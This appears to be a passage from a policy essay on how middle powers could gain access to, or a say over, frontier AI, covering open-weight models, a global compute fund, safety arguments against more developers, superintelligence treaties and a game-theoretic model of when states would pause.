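Open-weight models are the cheapest remedy, but Chinese companies publish most of the leading ones and could stop, so a country that relies on these models can't be sure of getting the next version.

Middle powers can reduce that risk by training open models themselves. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, along with its training data and methods, so other countries could in principle rebuild it. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, and the developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token:

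6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about a sixteenth of the 10²⁶ threshold that American laws commonly set for frontier models. An opinion article in Dhaka Courier calls for expanding a nonprofit service that offers Apertus and other open models worldwide, but says middle powers must also close the gap with the best models.

Open weights answer the domination objection well for models that a country can already run, and they make access less unequal, but they also make misuse harder to stop. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can close a criminal's account or fix a faulty safeguard. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, and users can remove many safeguards with a little extra training.

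### A global fund

The UN advisory body's proposed fund for AI capacity would cost up to $1 billion a year. By the Indian government's figures, renting a GPU at world prices costs about $2.20 an hour. If the fund spent the full $1 billion on chips, it could rent

$1 billion / ($2.20 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 52,000 GPUs

for a year. That would give about 440 to each of the 118 countries that had joined none of the AI initiatives the UN body examined. Many universities in those countries now have none. The fund would also have to pay for training, so the real number of GPUs would be lower.

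This answers the distributive objection but doesn't change who controls the chips and the best models. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria shows how far good governance rules can help. Poorer countries and civil society groups hold half the votes on its board, so recipients have a real say in how the fund spends its money, but much less say in how much it has. The United States pledged $4.6 billion in 2025, down from $6 billion in 2022.

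### The safety case against more developers

Many AI safety researchers would be alarmed if Europe, India and Japan could each afford a laboratory as good as OpenAI's and built one. Their greatest fear is that developers might lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all economically useful work. They have three main reasons to want fewer developers at the frontier.

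One argument against spreading control is that competition discourages caution. A developer that spends six months on safety tests may lose its lead, and the more rivals it has, the more likely it is that one of them will skip the tests. Newcomers are especially tempted to skip them because they start from behind. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues draw on a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, and expect that more competitors would make a pause harder to sustain.

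More developers also mean more chances for something to go wrong. If each of *n* developers independently has a probability *q* of losing control of a dangerous system, the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each developer carries a 5% risk, the total risk is about 10% with two developers and about 23% with five. These totals are too high if later developers learn from earlier ones' mistakes, or if the danger ends once somebody builds a safe system. Criminals and spies would also have five sets of model weights to steal instead of two. The laboratory Leicht proposes would spread dangerous knowledge too, because he wants it to hire researchers who know American companies' unpublished methods.

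The last reason is that spreading chipmaking would make a treaty harder to enforce. Governments can't use satellites to see what a computer program is doing, but they can count chips and find large data centres. A handful of companies now make the advanced chips, so inspectors would know where to start. If India and Brazil had their own chip industries, inspectors would have more factories to watch and more governments to persuade.

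Leicht reports in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that many safety advocates have hesitated to back European frontier models because they fear adding another competitor to the race. He thinks this is a bad reason to withhold support, though he accepts that the models may be a poor investment.

The safety case against spreading control hardly applies to a fund or to a Korean model a year behind the best. It applies most to a shared frontier laboratory and independent chip industries, which would also do the most to end domination. Anyone who wants outsiders to be fully independent therefore has to accept some extra risk or show that it is small.

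### Coalitions to limit superintelligence

Middle powers could instead try to stop the leaders from building the most dangerous systems. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. ControlAI has worked with the AI company Conjecture on a plan for middle powers to begin without either leader.

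Under the plan, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and limit imports of AI services from them. Members would respond to dangerous research with sanctions, then embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of the world's population.

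The EU and India together would just qualify, since the EU has about 18% of world GDP but under 6% of the population, and India has about 3.5% of GDP and 18% of the population. The EU, Britain, Japan and Canada would easily meet the GDP requirement but have only about 8% of the world's people. The rich middle powers would therefore need India or a large group of poorer countries, either of which could demand something in return.

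If it worked, the plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe and give outsiders real power over decisions in Washington and Beijing. That would answer the main instrumental objection and part of the domination objection. But it wouldn't increase anyone's share of AI, and it might leave everyone with less.

Leicht thinks the plan is hopeless, though he admires how openly it states what success would require. Members would have to commit everything with no way out, and each could gain by leaving first. He also thinks governments short of resources will not sacrifice their national interest for a global mission. The allies' response when Washington cut off their access to Fable in June 2026 supports him. They asked for explanations and fair treatment, so an embargo on the United States seems a long way off. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* recommends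 a gentler approach, in which middle powers use academic exchanges and non-governmental organisations to draw the United States and China into cooperating on safety.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, would put the United States and China in charge. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban superintelligence and all work that materially advances towards it, a halt that MIRI says could last for decades. A coalition led by the two countries would limit the size of training runs and track chips. Only members could own chips or factories that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

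MIRI's treaty would bind the two countries that lead it, so it would do more than keep others out. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could enforce the limits even if some countries refused to join. That makes the treaty more practical, but it relies on the concentration of control that outsiders object to. If Malawi stayed out, it would lose access to advanced chips under rules that Washington and Beijing had largely shaped. If the rules reliably bound the leaders too, they could meet the procedural standard for avoiding domination, but they could meet the democratic standard only if Malawi helped write them.

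### When would states prefer to stop?

Critics of a moratorium say that each leading state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues tested this with a game-theoretic model in which two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing improves a state's chance of getting superintelligence first, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe for both. Winning safely is worth 1 to a state and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. *C* is the harm from a catastrophe, measured on the same scale.

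If the two states are equally capable, each prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

C ≥ (W / 2r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) − 1

Here *r* is the risk of catastrophe from racing and *σ* measures uncertainty about the technology. A higher *σ* means that a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins. Roussel and colleagues derive a similar threshold for pausing even if the other state races. Their formulas give these results for equal rivals:

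| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| As in the first row, but with a 5% risk | C above 2.9 | C above 5.2 |

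In the first row, neither state will join a pause unless a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If the ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, so verification could make a pause possible. Human extinction would presumably put the ratio above 8.9. A government that races anyway must doubt the risk, give less weight to the harm, or face a situation different from the one in the model.

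A pause is harder to arrange when one state is ahead. With a lead of 0.2 on the model's scale and the other assumptions of the first row, the leader will pause once *C* passes about 1.4, whatever its rival does. The follower keeps racing until *C* reaches 3.6, because it sees a chance to overtake. Salib (2026) similarly argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to use threats to encourage a mutual deal.

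These results depend on strong assumptions. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk on surveys in which AI researchers gave very different answers. Pausing removes all risk in their model, but a real pause might only delay it. The states have no third option, such as developing AI more slowly, and they cannot punish a rival that breaks its promise. The race also ends as soon as someone wins.

The paper argues that the perceived danger is growing, so states may be closer to preferring a moratorium than most people assume. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Some of its evidence is also out of date. For instance, it cites President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025.

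### Sharing control without more laboratories

Concentrating AI development in a few hands hasn't prevented a race, though the safety case against spreading control assumes that few developers are safer than many. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a contest between the United States and China carries three dangers: a rival may overtake the country that started the race, the two may go to war, or both may lose control of AI. AI progress is harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so each side could misjudge the balance of power, and one that expected to fall permanently behind might attack first. They don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, which makes an American sprint look especially unwise. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that two developers are safe, but it doesn't show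 that adding a third would help.

Outsiders can also object that they never agreed to the risk. The United States and China have about 21% of the world's people, so nearly four in five of the potential victims of a global catastrophe live elsewhere. In Roussel and colleagues' model, *C* counts only the harm to the state making the choice. A government that ignored the harm to everyone else could find racing worthwhile even when it was a terrible bet for the world. That gives outsiders a strong claim to a say in how much risk the leading states take, but much less reason to start racing themselves.

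A country could have a say in frontier AI without having its own laboratory. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium through a joint company, Urenco, with a committee of the three governments overseeing sensitive decisions. Each shared control of a dangerous technology without running a separate programme. A similar committee, with members from countries that have no frontier project, could oversee an American or Chinese one. Shared projects need good security as well as good rules. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took Urenco centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor, and Pakistan used them to build its bomb.

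Guaranteed access would spread less power but might be easier to arrange. Forethought advises middle powers against building frontier AI because it thinks they would struggle to catch up with the United States. It suggests they seek access instead, and try to ensure that any superintelligence "refuses to crush middle powers". A binding right of access could also make a pause more likely. Losing the race would matter less to a country that could still use the winner's systems, which corresponds to a lower *W* in Roussel and colleagues' model. Reducing *W* from 1 to 0.7 halves the threshold for a mutual pause. Guaranteed access also adds no competitor, unlike a new laboratory. But it only makes a pause more likely if the United States and China themselves believe the guarantee.

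The International Atomic Energy Agency already runs a guarantee of this kind for nuclear fuel. Since 2019 it has kept enough low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan to fill one large reactor, for countries that lose their normal supply for reasons beyond their control. The fuel bank cost about $150 million and gave governments one less reason to build enrichment plants. An AI version could hold copies of frontier models in secure data centres under international control and run them for any country whose supplier cut it off. Unlike uranium, which keeps for decades, frontier models fall behind within months, so the US and Chinese governments would have to keep allowing the bank to add newer ones.
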